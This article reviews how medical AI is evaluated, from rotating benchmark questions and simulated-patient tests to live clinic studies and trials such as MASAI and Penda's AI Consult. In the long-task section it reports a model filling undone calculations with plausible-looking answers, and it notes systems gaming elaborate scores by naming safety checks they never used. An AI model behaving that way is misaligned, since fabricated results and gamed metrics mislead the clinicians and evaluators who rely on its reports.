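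### When a score falls between releases

Replacing a benchmark's questions makes memorised answers useless, but it also makes scores harder to compare. If a model scored 40% on January's questions and its successor scores 34% on July's, the successor may be worse or the July questions may be harder.

Wang and colleagues deal with this by retesting existing models each time they replace the questions. They also run a smaller private test each month, partly to catch developers who have tuned a model to the public questions. The table gives scores for four of the nine models they tracked.

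| | First half of 2025 | July 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.5% | 36.8% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.7% | 35.1% | 32.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27.3% | 28.7% | 26.0% |
| MedGemma 27B | 15.6% | 16.9% | 14.2% |

All nine models' scores rose by 1.3 or 1.4 points in July and then fell by 2.5 to 2.8 points in August. Models from different developers are unlikely to have improved and then deteriorated together, so the August questions were probably a little harder. However, the changes are surprisingly uniform, because each monthly set had only 140 items, making each item worth 0.7 points, and models of such different ability would normally gain and lose different numbers of correct answers. The table is therefore more useful as an illustration of the method than as a measurement of the change in difficulty.

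Retesting works only while the old models are still available, and companies withdraw them. An alternative is to keep some questions secret and include them in every release. Because these questions don't change, a change in the score on them must come from the model. If a change in the model affects old and new questions equally, then

change due to difficulty = change on new questions − change on repeated questions

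In the example, the score on new questions fell by six points. If the score on the repeated questions stayed the same, the whole fall came from harder questions. If the score on the repeated questions also fell by six points, the new model is worse. If it fell by two points, the model accounts for two points of the six-point fall and the questions for four.

The repeated questions have to stay secret for this to work. If the answers leak into the training data, the new model will score higher on them, and the formula will wrongly rate the new questions as harder. Leaks are a risk because testing a model on a company's servers means sending the company the questions. Someone also has to retire questions when medical knowledge changes. For example, if a repeated question relies on the pre-2016 definition of sepsis, a model that gives the current definition will be marked wrong.

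The secret set also has to be fairly large. Suppose that two versions of a model differ in whether they get a question right on 10% of questions. With n repeated questions, the margin of error on the difference between their scores is about

1.96 × √(0.10/n)

or 4.4 points for 200 questions. Detecting a change of two points takes about 960. Wang and colleagues estimate that each full update of LiveClin already costs $53,500, of which $45,000 goes on checking the questions. The automated attacks cost only $8 to $12 per 100 questions, but no doctor reviews each altered question at that price.

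## Can simulated patients and record systems test whole clinical tasks?

A model tested on rewritten questions still cannot ask questions of its own, and past records lack answers and test results that nobody requested. Interactive benchmarks fill these gaps by simulating the patient, the hospital's record system, or both. In two such benchmarks from 2026, the best AI systems complete only about half of the tasks.

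### The parts of an interactive test

A full interactive test has five parts. A hidden case file holds the patient's history, test results and diagnosis. An LLM plays the patient, using only what the patient would know. The system under test has a fixed set of actions, such as asking a question, ordering a test or prescribing a drug. A record system stores each order and returns results. A scorer compares what the system under test did with what it should have done. Some benchmarks leave out the patient or the record system.

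The table shows an invented case with all five parts, based on the visit of the 58-year-old woman who mentioned her cough only as she got up to leave.

| Step | The system under test | The simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Reads "woman, 58, tired for two months" | Keeps the cough and the diagnosis hidden |
| Ask | Asks if she has noticed anything else | The patient mentions her cough |
| Order | Orders a chest X-ray and blood tests | The record lists both as pending |
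| Wait | Tells her what should bring her back sooner | The record later shows an X-ray report of a shadow on the lung |
| Decide | Refers her urgently to a lung clinic and writes a note | The scorer checks that the referral exists |

If the system never asks the second question, it sees only tiredness, may order only blood tests and never gets the X-ray report. Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2026), in *PhysicianBench*, describe this dependence formally. At turn t the system picks an action aₜ from its instructions and what it has seen so far, and the state of the record changes by a fixed rule:

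sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ)

Prescribing a drug changes the simulation's state, but looking up a blood result does not. The system being tested never has access to the whole state, so it has to select which information to retrieve.

Current benchmarks handle the waiting step worst. In the simulators described below, a result comes back as soon as the system requests it. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* points out that real laboratory results can arrive hours after the first assessment and a specialist's opinion days later, and that a system has to incorporate them without contradicting its earlier advice.

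### Diagnosis one question at a time

*AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026) uses four LLMs. One plays the doctor being tested, and the other three play the patient, supply test results and judge the final diagnosis. The main set has 215 cases made from MedQA questions, and the doctor gets 20 turns per case. Among the 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, correctly diagnosing 62.1% of cases. Three human doctors averaged 54%, but the margin of error was nearly 30 percentage points because there were so few of them.

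Those scores are now out of date, but the same experiments help explain why conversation is harder than an exam. GPT-4 uncovered only 67% of the relevant facts on average, with 72% in the cases it got right and 63% in those it got wrong. Cutting the limit from 20 turns to ten lowered its accuracy from 52% to 25%, partly because it ran out of turns before giving a diagnosis. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (2026) found that systems that could browse the web and run code did only modestly better than plain LLMs, while processing more than ten times as much text. They reached 60.3% on the exam-based cases and 28.0% on cases from hospital records.

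Microsoft's benchmark, described in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters. One begins with a 29-year-old woman in hospital with a sore throat and bleeding around her tonsils. The system being tested can ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. An LLM called the gatekeeper has the full case and reveals only what each question or test would have revealed in practice. The benchmark also assigns costs, with each visit at $300 and tests at the prices a large US health system charged in 2023.

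| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, economical setting | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, most accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

MAI-DxO is Microsoft's own system, in which one model plays a panel of five doctors. One argues for cheaper tests, and another looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The most accurate setting gets 5.6 more cases right in every 100 than the economical one but costs $4,787 more per case. That is about $85,000 for each extra correct diagnosis, which a ranking by accuracy alone would not show.

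The doctors' 20% score is weak evidence about ordinary practice, because they were generalists working on cases that are hard even for specialists. Every case also ends in a diagnosis notable enough to be discussed in a journal, so a system that suspects serious disease in everyone is penalized only through the cost of the tests.

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) combined a simulated patient with a working record system. Its LLM agent, MIRA, handled 574 emergency department cases from a Boston hospital, covering eight illnesses. In a typical appendicitis case, MIRA takes a history, requests the examination findings, orders blood tests and then a scan, starts medication, books the operation and recommends admission. MIRA was right in 87.8% of the 311 cases that doctors also worked through, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified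 doctors and 71.1% for a group made up mostly of trainees.

The cases were tidier than those in a real emergency department. Ferber and colleagues kept only patients whose admission and discharge diagnoses matched, which excluded those who were initially misdiagnosed. They also dropped cases that lacked an essential scan. The interface may also have held the doctors back, because it offered 246 separate blood tests but none of the ready-made panels that doctors normally order. The board-certified doctors requested 28.3% of the blood tests the hospital had run, compared with 51.1% for MIRA.

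### Work inside the record system

Other benchmarks have no simulated patient and test whether a model can use hospital data. *MedAgentBench* (2025) has 300 tasks on the records of 100 patients, which contain more than 700,000 entries. Most of its tasks take one step, such as looking up a laboratory value or placing an order. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* reports a score of 70% on this benchmark, which comes from the models of early 2025.

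PhysicianBench has longer tasks, which need an average of 27 calls to the record system. Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues adapted them from 100 written consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist a question. The model has to search the record, reach a decision, place the orders and write a note. Each task has about seven checkpoints, and a model completes the task only if it passes them all. GPT-5.5 completed 46.3% of tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 31.7% and the best open model 18.7%.

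About half of the failed checkpoints tested clinical reasoning. When Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues looked closely at the two leading models, they found few plainly wrong conclusions. More often the model had left out a dose, a plan for monitoring or a safety warning. The models also commonly recommended the right action in the note but did not place the order, a failure that would never show up in an exam. No doctors attempted the tasks, so nobody knows how many checkpoints a busy specialist would miss.

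Microsoft Research's HealthAgentBench tests work closer to that of a radiologist, pathologist or data analyst. The first version, from June 2026, had 54 tasks. The best system, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex software, completed about 42% of them, according to Sina's Chinese news report *微软研究院打造的医疗AI"考场"* (2026). The same model completed 35% in a different program, so the score depends on the software as well as the model.

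Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have since changed the tasks in *HealthAgentBench* and increased their number to 75. Claude Opus 5.5 now leads with 57.3%, followed by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 50.7% each. The table gives the best result by any of the six systems on some task types.

| Task | Best result |
|---|---|
| Answer detailed questions from patient records | 6 of 6 |
| Build a model that predicts illness or survival | 11 of 11 |
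| Mark the tumour on a tissue slide | 9 of 10 |
| Find errors planted in a hospital database | 4 of 8 |
| Label every abnormality on a CT scan | 3 of 10 |
| Answer questions about an MRI scan | 2 of 10 |

The pass mark varies by task, since a prediction model only has to match a standard method, while a CT scan task fails if one label is wrong. The overall score of 57.3% is also imprecise because each system attempted each task only once, and its margin of error runs from about 46% to 68%. But Claude Opus 5 scored only 32.0% on the same tasks, 25 points below its successor. PhysicianBench's 46% dates from May 2026 and is probably out of date too.

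### Why long tasks go wrong

If a system gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes n steps with probability

P(success) = pⁿ

If p is 95%, a system completes ten steps 60% of the time and 20 steps 36% of the time. To complete 20 steps 90% of the time, it would need to get 99.5% of steps right. GPT-5.5 completed 46% of PhysicianBench tasks, so the formula implies that it passed about 89% of checkpoints (0.89^6.7 = 0.46), which would be a respectable exam mark.

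The steps in a real task are not independent, because one mistake can cause others. One PhysicianBench task concerns a 69-year-old woman whose adrenal glands make too little cortisol. The cause lay outside the glands (secondary adrenal insufficiency), but Claude Opus 4.6 concluded from one raised hormone level that the glands themselves had failed. It therefore recommended a drug she did not need, which could raise her blood pressure, and repeated the wrong diagnosis in its final note. In a separate error, the model wrote in the note that she needed an urgent heart referral but never made one.

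A system can also correct its own mistakes. If it corrects four out of five, a 95% success rate per step rises to 99%, and a 20-step task succeeds 82% of the time. In a hospital, a pharmacist or nurse may catch some of the remaining mistakes, but these benchmarks don't include that check.

HealthAgentBench tests the effect of task length directly by presenting the same 51 questions about patient records once as five separate tasks and once as a single long one. Claude Opus 5 answered 48 correctly in the separate tasks but only 27 in the long one, where it left 24 calculations undone and filled the gaps with the most common answers from its training examples. A reader could mistake these for real results. Opus 5.5 answered all 51 correctly in both formats, splitting the long task among four copies of itself. Better organisation can therefore remove the loss of accuracy on long tasks, at least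 when the questions divide neatly.

GPT-5.5 also performed inconsistently when Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues ran each task three times. It completed 57% of tasks at least once but only 28% all three times. If every task had been equally hard, with a 46% chance of success on each run, it would have completed only about 10% all three times. So GPT-5.5 handles some tasks dependably and almost never completes others. It completed the remaining 29% once or twice, and on tasks like these, a hospital that tried the system once would learn little about whether it would succeed the next time.

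### Scoring the route as well as the answer

A system that ordered a full-body scan for every tired patient would find the woman's tumour, but it would also expose many healthy people to radiation and false alarms. Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues (2026), in *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, argue that a benchmark should therefore score the whole course of a case. They would assess whether each action made sense at that point, whether the system avoided unsafe steps such as prescribing without checking for contraindications, and whether it wasted tests, referrals or money.

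Doctors can investigate the same case in several equally good ways. One might start with an X-ray and another with a CT scan. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues want panels of clinicians to define a range of acceptable practice instead of one correct sequence. *Challenges of Single-Reference Benchmarks for Clinical Reasoning* takes a similar view, but adds that an unusual decision still has to be safe and follow from the evidence. Current scoring allows less variation. Ferber and colleagues measured how closely MIRA's orders matched those of the Boston hospital, although a doctor who reaches the same diagnosis with fewer blood tests may be doing better.

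Benchmarks need a separate score for the decision to hand over to a person. *Toward Workflow-Aware Benchmarking for Healthcare NLP Agents* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes short episodes with five elements: the starting documents, an event that changes the situation, a list of allowed actions, a reference decision and marking rules. In one example, a patient writes that their breathlessness has worsened since a change of medication. The better response may be a brief acknowledgement and an immediate handover to staff, although a fluent explanation would score well on an ordinary benchmark. The scorer would also check that the handover contained the necessary facts and that the system had dropped any outdated ones.

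For the decision itself they suggest

U = u_TP × TP + u_TN × TN − c_FN × FN − c_FP × FP

where TP and TN count correct decisions to hand over or not, FN counts missed handovers, FP counts unnecessary ones, and the weights u and c set the value of a correct decision and the cost of an error. Yao and colleagues have no results yet, but Ferber and colleagues' data on hospital admission show what the formula does. In 80 constructed cases, a version of MIRA admitted all 38 patients who needed a bed and nine of the 42 who didn't. Imagine a rival that missed four of the 38 and admitted only one patient unnecessarily. The rival would be more accurate, with 94% of decisions correct against 89%. But if only errors count, and a missed admission costs ten times as much as an unnecessary one, MIRA scores −9 and the rival −41. MIRA comes out ahead whenever a missed admission is more than twice as bad.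 Yao and colleagues want the costs fixed before the test, so that nobody can choose them to suit a favourite.

More elaborate scoring also gives developers more to exploit. A system could learn to mention every safety check without using the answers, and Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues warn against metrics that reward such behaviour.

### Are the simulated patients too cooperative?

Schmidgall and colleagues had three clinicians, all co-authors, rate 20 AgentClinic conversations. The clinicians gave the simulated patients 6.7 out of 10 for realism and complained that the patients talked too much and repeated the doctor's questions. The doctor's score also depended on which model played the patient. GPT-4 as the doctor scored 52% with a GPT-4 patient, 48% with a GPT-3.5 patient and 46% with a Mixtral patient, perhaps because the GPT-4 patient volunteered more details. Schmidgall and colleagues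 recommend testing each system with several patient models.

Models told to play difficult patients do not always comply. GPT-4 openly refused to play a patient with a gender bias in 25 of 215 conversations. Training a model to be polite and helpful may make it poor at simulating patients who are suspicious, embarrassed or confused.

MIRA's simulated patients answer from the history in the hospital's discharge summary, which a doctor wrote after questioning the real patient and organizing the answers. Ferber and colleagues accept that the simulated patients therefore give more orderly answers than real ones, who leave things out and contradict themselves, but they offer three responses to this concern.

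The patient model was reliable in testing. When 622 questions were reworded and put to it again, its answers agreed 99.4% of the time. It never revealed the diagnosis too early, even under 880 attempts to trick it. This is good evidence that the test is fair and repeatable, but many real patients don't give the same clear answer every time.

Ferber and colleagues also made the patients harder to deal with. Some were very anxious, some were convinced that they were healthy or had cancer, and some spoke only German or French. MIRA's accuracy fell by 1.2 to 10.0 percentage points across six such changes, and no fall was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. They call this stable performance. But with 80 cases per change, the study could not rule out a loss of ten points. Also, none of the changes made patients forget their main symptom.

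Finally, they argue that any excess clarity in the simulated patients helped everyone equally, because the doctors questioned the same patients. But it may have helped the doctors less. Doctors spend years learning to get a usable history from people who ramble or hold back, and an orderly patient takes away the advantage of that skill.

*Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) presents a benchmark with ambiguous patients, vague requests from doctors, and a record system. It is a step towards messier encounters, but according to the paper, the patients are still tied to predefined scenarios.

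### Results for tests that nobody ran

A published case contains only the tests that its doctors ordered. In early trials of Microsoft's benchmark, the system being tested often requested others, and the gatekeeper replied "Not Available". From that reply, the system could infer that it had departed from what the real doctors did. Nori and colleagues therefore had the gatekeeper invent plausible results that fitted the rest of the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, which included both real and invented results, and flagged eight as possible problems. None of the eight revealed the diagnosis.

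This solves the problem of hints, but the invented results may be too neat. The gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis and generates findings consistent with it. In practice, a scan can show a harmless lump that leads to weeks of further tests, and a blood sample can spoil on the way to the laboratory. The benchmark penalizes a system for ordering too many tests, but the system may never face the misleading results that those tests can produce.

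AgentClinic also uses an LLM to supply test results, and its raters noticed that the LLM sometimes left out values a doctor would need. Schmidgall and colleagues suggest drawing results from a database instead. That would prevent invented values, but results would again be missing for tests that nobody ran.

### When another model does the marking

Code can check whether a prescription exists and has the right dose. Most of these benchmarks use an LLM for judgements that code cannot easily make, such as whether "bacterial endocarditis" should get the same mark as "infective endocarditis due to *Staphylococcus aureus*". PhysicianBench uses both methods, along with a hybrid in which an LLM finds a number in the model's note and code compares it with the correct value.

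Nori and colleagues had physicians re-mark 112 diagnoses that o3 had judged, half from their best system and half from doctors. The physicians and o3 disagreed on five, and in four of those o3 had been too strict. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), their agreement was 0.70 for the system's diagnoses and 0.87 for the doctors'. Because MAI-DxO's best results also came from o3, o3 might have marked its own work too generously, but its errors were mostly too strict, which suggests that any such bias was small. The evidence that AgentClinic's judge is reliable is weaker. Schmidgall and colleagues cite general research in which strong LLMs agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, and they did not test how much a different judge would change their scores.

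Grading errors compound across checkpoints, just as the system's own errors do. If graders wrongly failed 2% of good answers at each checkpoint, a perfect system would fail about 13% of PhysicianBench's tasks (1 − 0.98^6.7). Part of the gap between 46% and 100% could therefore come from grading errors. Wrongly passing bad answers would raise the score.

All of these checks compare a simulation with a written record or an expert's opinion, not with real patients. The Oxford experiment compared simulated users with real people, and the simulated users failed to predict which scenarios real people would find hard. Ferber and colleagues say MIRA needs prospective studies in real clinics, and researchers have since taken AMIE, Google's conversational system, from simulated patients to real ones. Researchers could check a benchmark in a similar way by testing the same system with real and simulated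 patients who have the same complaints, then comparing the information it gathered and the decisions it made with each group.

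## What can only testing in live care show?

Simulated patients never miss appointments or come to harm, and most simulations leave out doctors who are too busy to read the system's output. To study these problems, researchers have to run a system in a working clinic. They usually go through four stages.

| Stage | What happens | What it adds | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The system processes live data, but staff don't see the output | Effects of late results, missing fields and the current mix of patients | How people respond |
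| Supervised use | Patients or staff use the system while a clinician watches | What people type, whether staff read the output, common dangers | Whether patients are better off |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides who gets care with the system | The system's effect on care and patients | Rare harms, later versions, later years |
| Monitoring | Someone keeps checking the system in routine use | Rare harms, drift and the effects of updates | What would have happened without it |

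Mass General Brigham's silent run of Epic's sepsis model, for example, measured how well the model ranked patients but could not show whether an alert would have changed anyone's treatment.

### Google's AMIE and 100 real patients

AMIE is an LLM system that takes a patient's history by text chat and suggests possible diagnoses. In earlier studies with actors as patients, it diagnosed better than primary care doctors, though those doctors also had to work by text. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it at a large primary care practice in Boston. Patients with an urgent care appointment chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand, and their doctor received the transcript and a summary.

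Another doctor watched every chat through a shared screen. The supervisor had to stop the chat if someone was at risk of harm, if the chat badly distressed the patient, if AMIE might cause clinical harm or if the patient asked to stop. None of the 100 chats met these criteria. The supervisor spoke to the patient on three occasions, once to rule out a possible emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care and once to correct a date.

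A hundred chats are too few to rule out uncommon dangers. If a share r of chats were dangerous enough to stop, the chance of seeing none in 100 would be

(1 − r)^100

which is about 5% when r is 3%. The result is therefore compatible with a rate of up to about three in 100. Clinic staff had also screened out emergencies, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints. The study could not show whether AMIE would send a real patient to an emergency department in time.

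Eight weeks after the visits, three doctors reviewed the records of the 98 patients who kept their appointments to settle on a final diagnosis for each. AMIE's list of up to seven suggestions included that diagnosis, or something very close, in 90% of cases. That match was in the top three in 75% of cases and first in 56%. In 52 of the 98 cases no test had confirmed the diagnosis, so the reviewers relied on the judgement of a treating doctor, who may have read AMIE's list. This could have raised AMIE's score. Its accuracy was somewhat higher in those cases, but the difference could be due to chance.

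Other doctors then rated AMIE's diagnoses and plans against those of the treating doctors, without being told which was which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but the treating doctors' plans were more practical and more cost-effective. AMIE could not examine the patient or see the medical record, so its plans may have had to cover more possible diagnoses, which tends to mean more tests. The treating doctors could do both and also had AMIE's transcript, so the comparison doesn't show how they would have done without it.

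The study also found problems a simulation would probably have missed. Two patients wanted to discuss something other than the complaint they had booked for, and this came out only during the chat. In 16 of the 60 surveys doctors returned, the doctor had not had a chance to read AMIE's material. Patients also trusted AMIE less than the actors had. Halfway through, AMIE became so slow that the researchers replaced its model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the results come from a mixture of two systems.

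Every patient in the study used AMIE. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether the chats improved anyone's care.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, a clinician with a three-year diploma. Its AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o to check the record as the officer fills it in. A green mark means no concerns, a yellow mark comes with optional advice, and a red mark is an alert that the officer has to acknowledge before continuing.

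*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how live use changed the tool's design. Officers had to click a button to use the first version, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda then tried running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. The final version runs whenever the officer moves on from an important field. Penda also had to relax the threshold for red alerts, because the tool was flagging gaps in the patient's history that officers had no time to fill. A test on past records would not reveal that good advice can come too late in a visit to be useful.

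Penda gave the tool to about half of its clinicians, and Korom and colleagues compared the two groups across 39,849 visits. Independent doctors who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI Consult. That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o.

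The main weakness is that the reviewers saw only the notes, so the study can't separate better care from better record-keeping. AI Consult prompts officers to write fuller notes, so an officer who had always asked about allergies but never recorded the answer would appear to give better care just by starting to record it.

### Reviewers who had met the patient

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of reviewer in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers saw 660 patients. For each patient, the health worker drafted a care plan, received feedback from an LLM and could then revise the plan. A doctor at the clinic independently examined the same patient and provided the actual treatment, so no patient received care based on the LLM's advice. The doctor later rated the plans from before and after the LLM's feedback without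 being told which was which.

The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the LLM had helped them give better care in 95% of cases. The doctors who had examined the patients saw little improvement. They found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the LLM's feedback lowered that by about one percentage point, which could be due to chance. Slightly fewer plans left out a needed drug, but tests the doctors considered useless rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients.

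Academic doctors also reviewed the notes for 59 of the patients. They found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the rate was 16 percentage points lower in the revised ones. The doctors who had treated these patients found a drop of only four points. Most of the disagreement seems to be about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academics had more training and may have been right about the long-term benefits of treating it. The doctors on site may have known that a patient had come about something else or was unlikely to keep taking the tablets. Abaluck and colleagues chose the 59 cases because the original plans looked especially harmful or the ratings had changed a lot, so the size of the disagreement may not be typical.

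Laboratory tests provide a check that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. After the LLM's feedback, the health workers added 27 tests for anaemia, and only one (3.7%) came back positive, compared with 11% when the researchers offered the test to every adult with relevant symptoms. However, the feedback also led the health workers to drop 30 malaria tests that would have been negative.

The health workers were also poor at filtering the advice. About 53% of the LLM's recommendations would have brought a plan closer to the doctor's, compared with 58% of those the health workers followed, only slightly better than choosing at random. The doctor's plan is an imperfect standard, and these health workers were seeing many patients they would normally have referred. Even so, the results are a reason to be cautious about the 2025 Penda findings, which relied on notes alone.

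### The randomised trial at Penda

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested AI Consult with patient outcomes as the main measure. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. Researchers phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit without knowing which group they were in. Treatment failure meant that a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Family doctors, who also did not know the patient's group, judged each possible case.

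Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial found no clear effect.

The raw figures slightly favour the control group while the adjusted figure favours AI Consult, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At Kawangware, 329 patients saw an officer who had the tool and 24 saw one who didn't, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. The invented example below illustrates this with two clinics, one of which has sicker patients.

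| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 failures in 1,000 (3.0%) | 20 in 500 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 5 failures in 500 (1.0%) | 12 in 1,000 (1.2%) |
| Both clinics | 35 failures in 1,500 (2.3%) | 32 in 1,500 (2.1%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall, because more of its patients come from the clinic with sicker patients. In the real trial, the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, although each was very imprecise.

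The notes again improved. In a sample of 2,000 visits, officers with AI Consult had about 70% higher odds of a better rating for their diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness, but the panel was again judging written notes. The trial found no clear change in whether patients with a fever received the right antibiotics, or in the treatment of high blood pressure. Average spending on antibiotics fell by $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 the LLM cost per patient, though that figure leaves out the other costs of running the tool.

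Officers often didn't do what the tool advised, which may be part of the explanation. Experts reviewed 1,000 of its red alerts and rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the officer's decision about whether to follow it was justified in only 28% of cases. The 92% rating alone would therefore have been a poor guide to the care patients received.

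Agweyu and colleagues suggest other reasons for the small effect. Penda already audited its officers' work, which left less room for improvement, and officers in the two groups worked in the same clinics and could share ideas. A current model might do better than GPT-4o if officers acted on its advice.

### How small an effect could the trial have found?

The trial was designed to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. A smaller fall would still matter to patients, but finding one takes far more of them. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of patients needed in each group is about

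n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, this gives

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) / 0.005² ≈ 10,800

The formula treats patients as independent, but patients of the same officer tend to have similar results because they share that officer's habits. With m patients per officer, the sample has to grow by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

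where ρ measures how alike one officer's patients are. Agweyu and colleagues planned for about 90 patients per officer and a design effect of 1.5, which corresponds to a ρ of only 0.006.

| Fall in treatment failure | Patients per group, if independent | Patients per group, with clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 3,500 |
| 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 16,200 |
| 2.0% to 1.74% | 42,600 | 64,000 |

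The last row shows what would be needed if treatment failures fell by 13%, as treatment errors did in the 2025 study. With about 4,700 patients per group, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.5% if AI Consult caused one.

So the trial is weak evidence that AI Consult doesn't help, but better evidence against a large increase in treatment failure, since the upper limit of the confidence interval is 8% higher odds. It provides little evidence about rare harms, because only 31 of the analysed patients died or were hospitalised, 14 with the tool and 17 without. Simulations suggested that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in such events.

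Few other LLM trials can supply the missing evidence. Chen and colleagues found only 19 randomised trials up to September 2025, 0.4% of the studies in their review. At least a quarter of all the studies had a sample size below 30.

### Why accuracy carried over in breast screening

The MASAI trial in Sweden is a clear success for a predictive model. It randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women either to the country's ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them would read it (Lund University, *AI support in breast cancer screening*). The final results come from Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, and the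 detection rates come from *Augmentation or erosion*.

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are found after a normal screening result and before the next screening round, so they are the best check on whether the software was causing radiologists to miss dangerous tumours. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported screening passed because the top of that interval, an 18% increase, was below the 20% limit the researchers had set in advance. The 12% reduction could be due to chance. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do with AI.

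The rise in sensitivity needs careful interpretation because sensitivity counts every cancer found at screening as a success, whether or not it would have caused harm. The AI group had roughly 75 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would not otherwise have come to light within two years. Some were probably dangerous tumours caught early, while others may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, views the extra detections favourably because most were small, invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Data on deaths from breast cancer would help settle the question, but the trial did not measure them.

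The software's accuracy on archived scans was a fair guide to what happened in MASAI. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the version used in the trial gave its highest risk score to 87.1% of the cancers found by screening in a set of past cases. All four assumptions behind a static score were also fairly safe here. A screening programme invites women by age, so its archived cases resemble future ones. Two years of follow-up reveals many of the cancers that radiologists missed, so the labels don't depend only on what they suspected at the time. The task is the same in the test and in the clinic, because the software reads a standard image and nobody has to choose what to tell it. The score led to a fixed action, a second reading, and radiologists still made the decisions. MASAI did not test whether these conditions explain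 why the accuracy carried over, but AMIE and AI Consult each lacked at least two of them.

Good results in one setting may not carry over to another. *Augmentation or erosion* describes two randomised trials in which software for bowel examinations helped doctors find adenomas in more patients, raising the share from 40.4% to 54.8% in one trial and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other. The community trial that Reinke and colleagues cite found no such benefit.

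### Late labels and new versions

A trial tests one version of a system over a limited period, so somebody has to keep checking the system after launch. The first difficulty is that the right answers often aren't known until much later. The last women joined the MASAI trial in December 2022, and the results on interval cancers came out in January 2026. If a company updates its software every six months and the right answers take two years, it will have released four newer versions by the time the original's results are complete.

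An update can also improve one measure without improving the one that matters. In the comparison of software versions, the share of screen-detected cancers given the highest score rose from 87.1% with the old version to 93.5% with the new one. For interval cancers, the share was 45.0% with the old version and 44.5% with the new. The new version was better at recognising cancers that radiologists had already found, but no better at recognising those they had missed.

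While hospitals wait for labels, they can track signals that are available sooner, such as the number of alerts, the share of missing data and how often staff override the system. These signals show that something has changed but rarely whether patients are worse off. Even when the labels arrive, a fall in accuracy may only mean that staff are treating flagged patients successfully.

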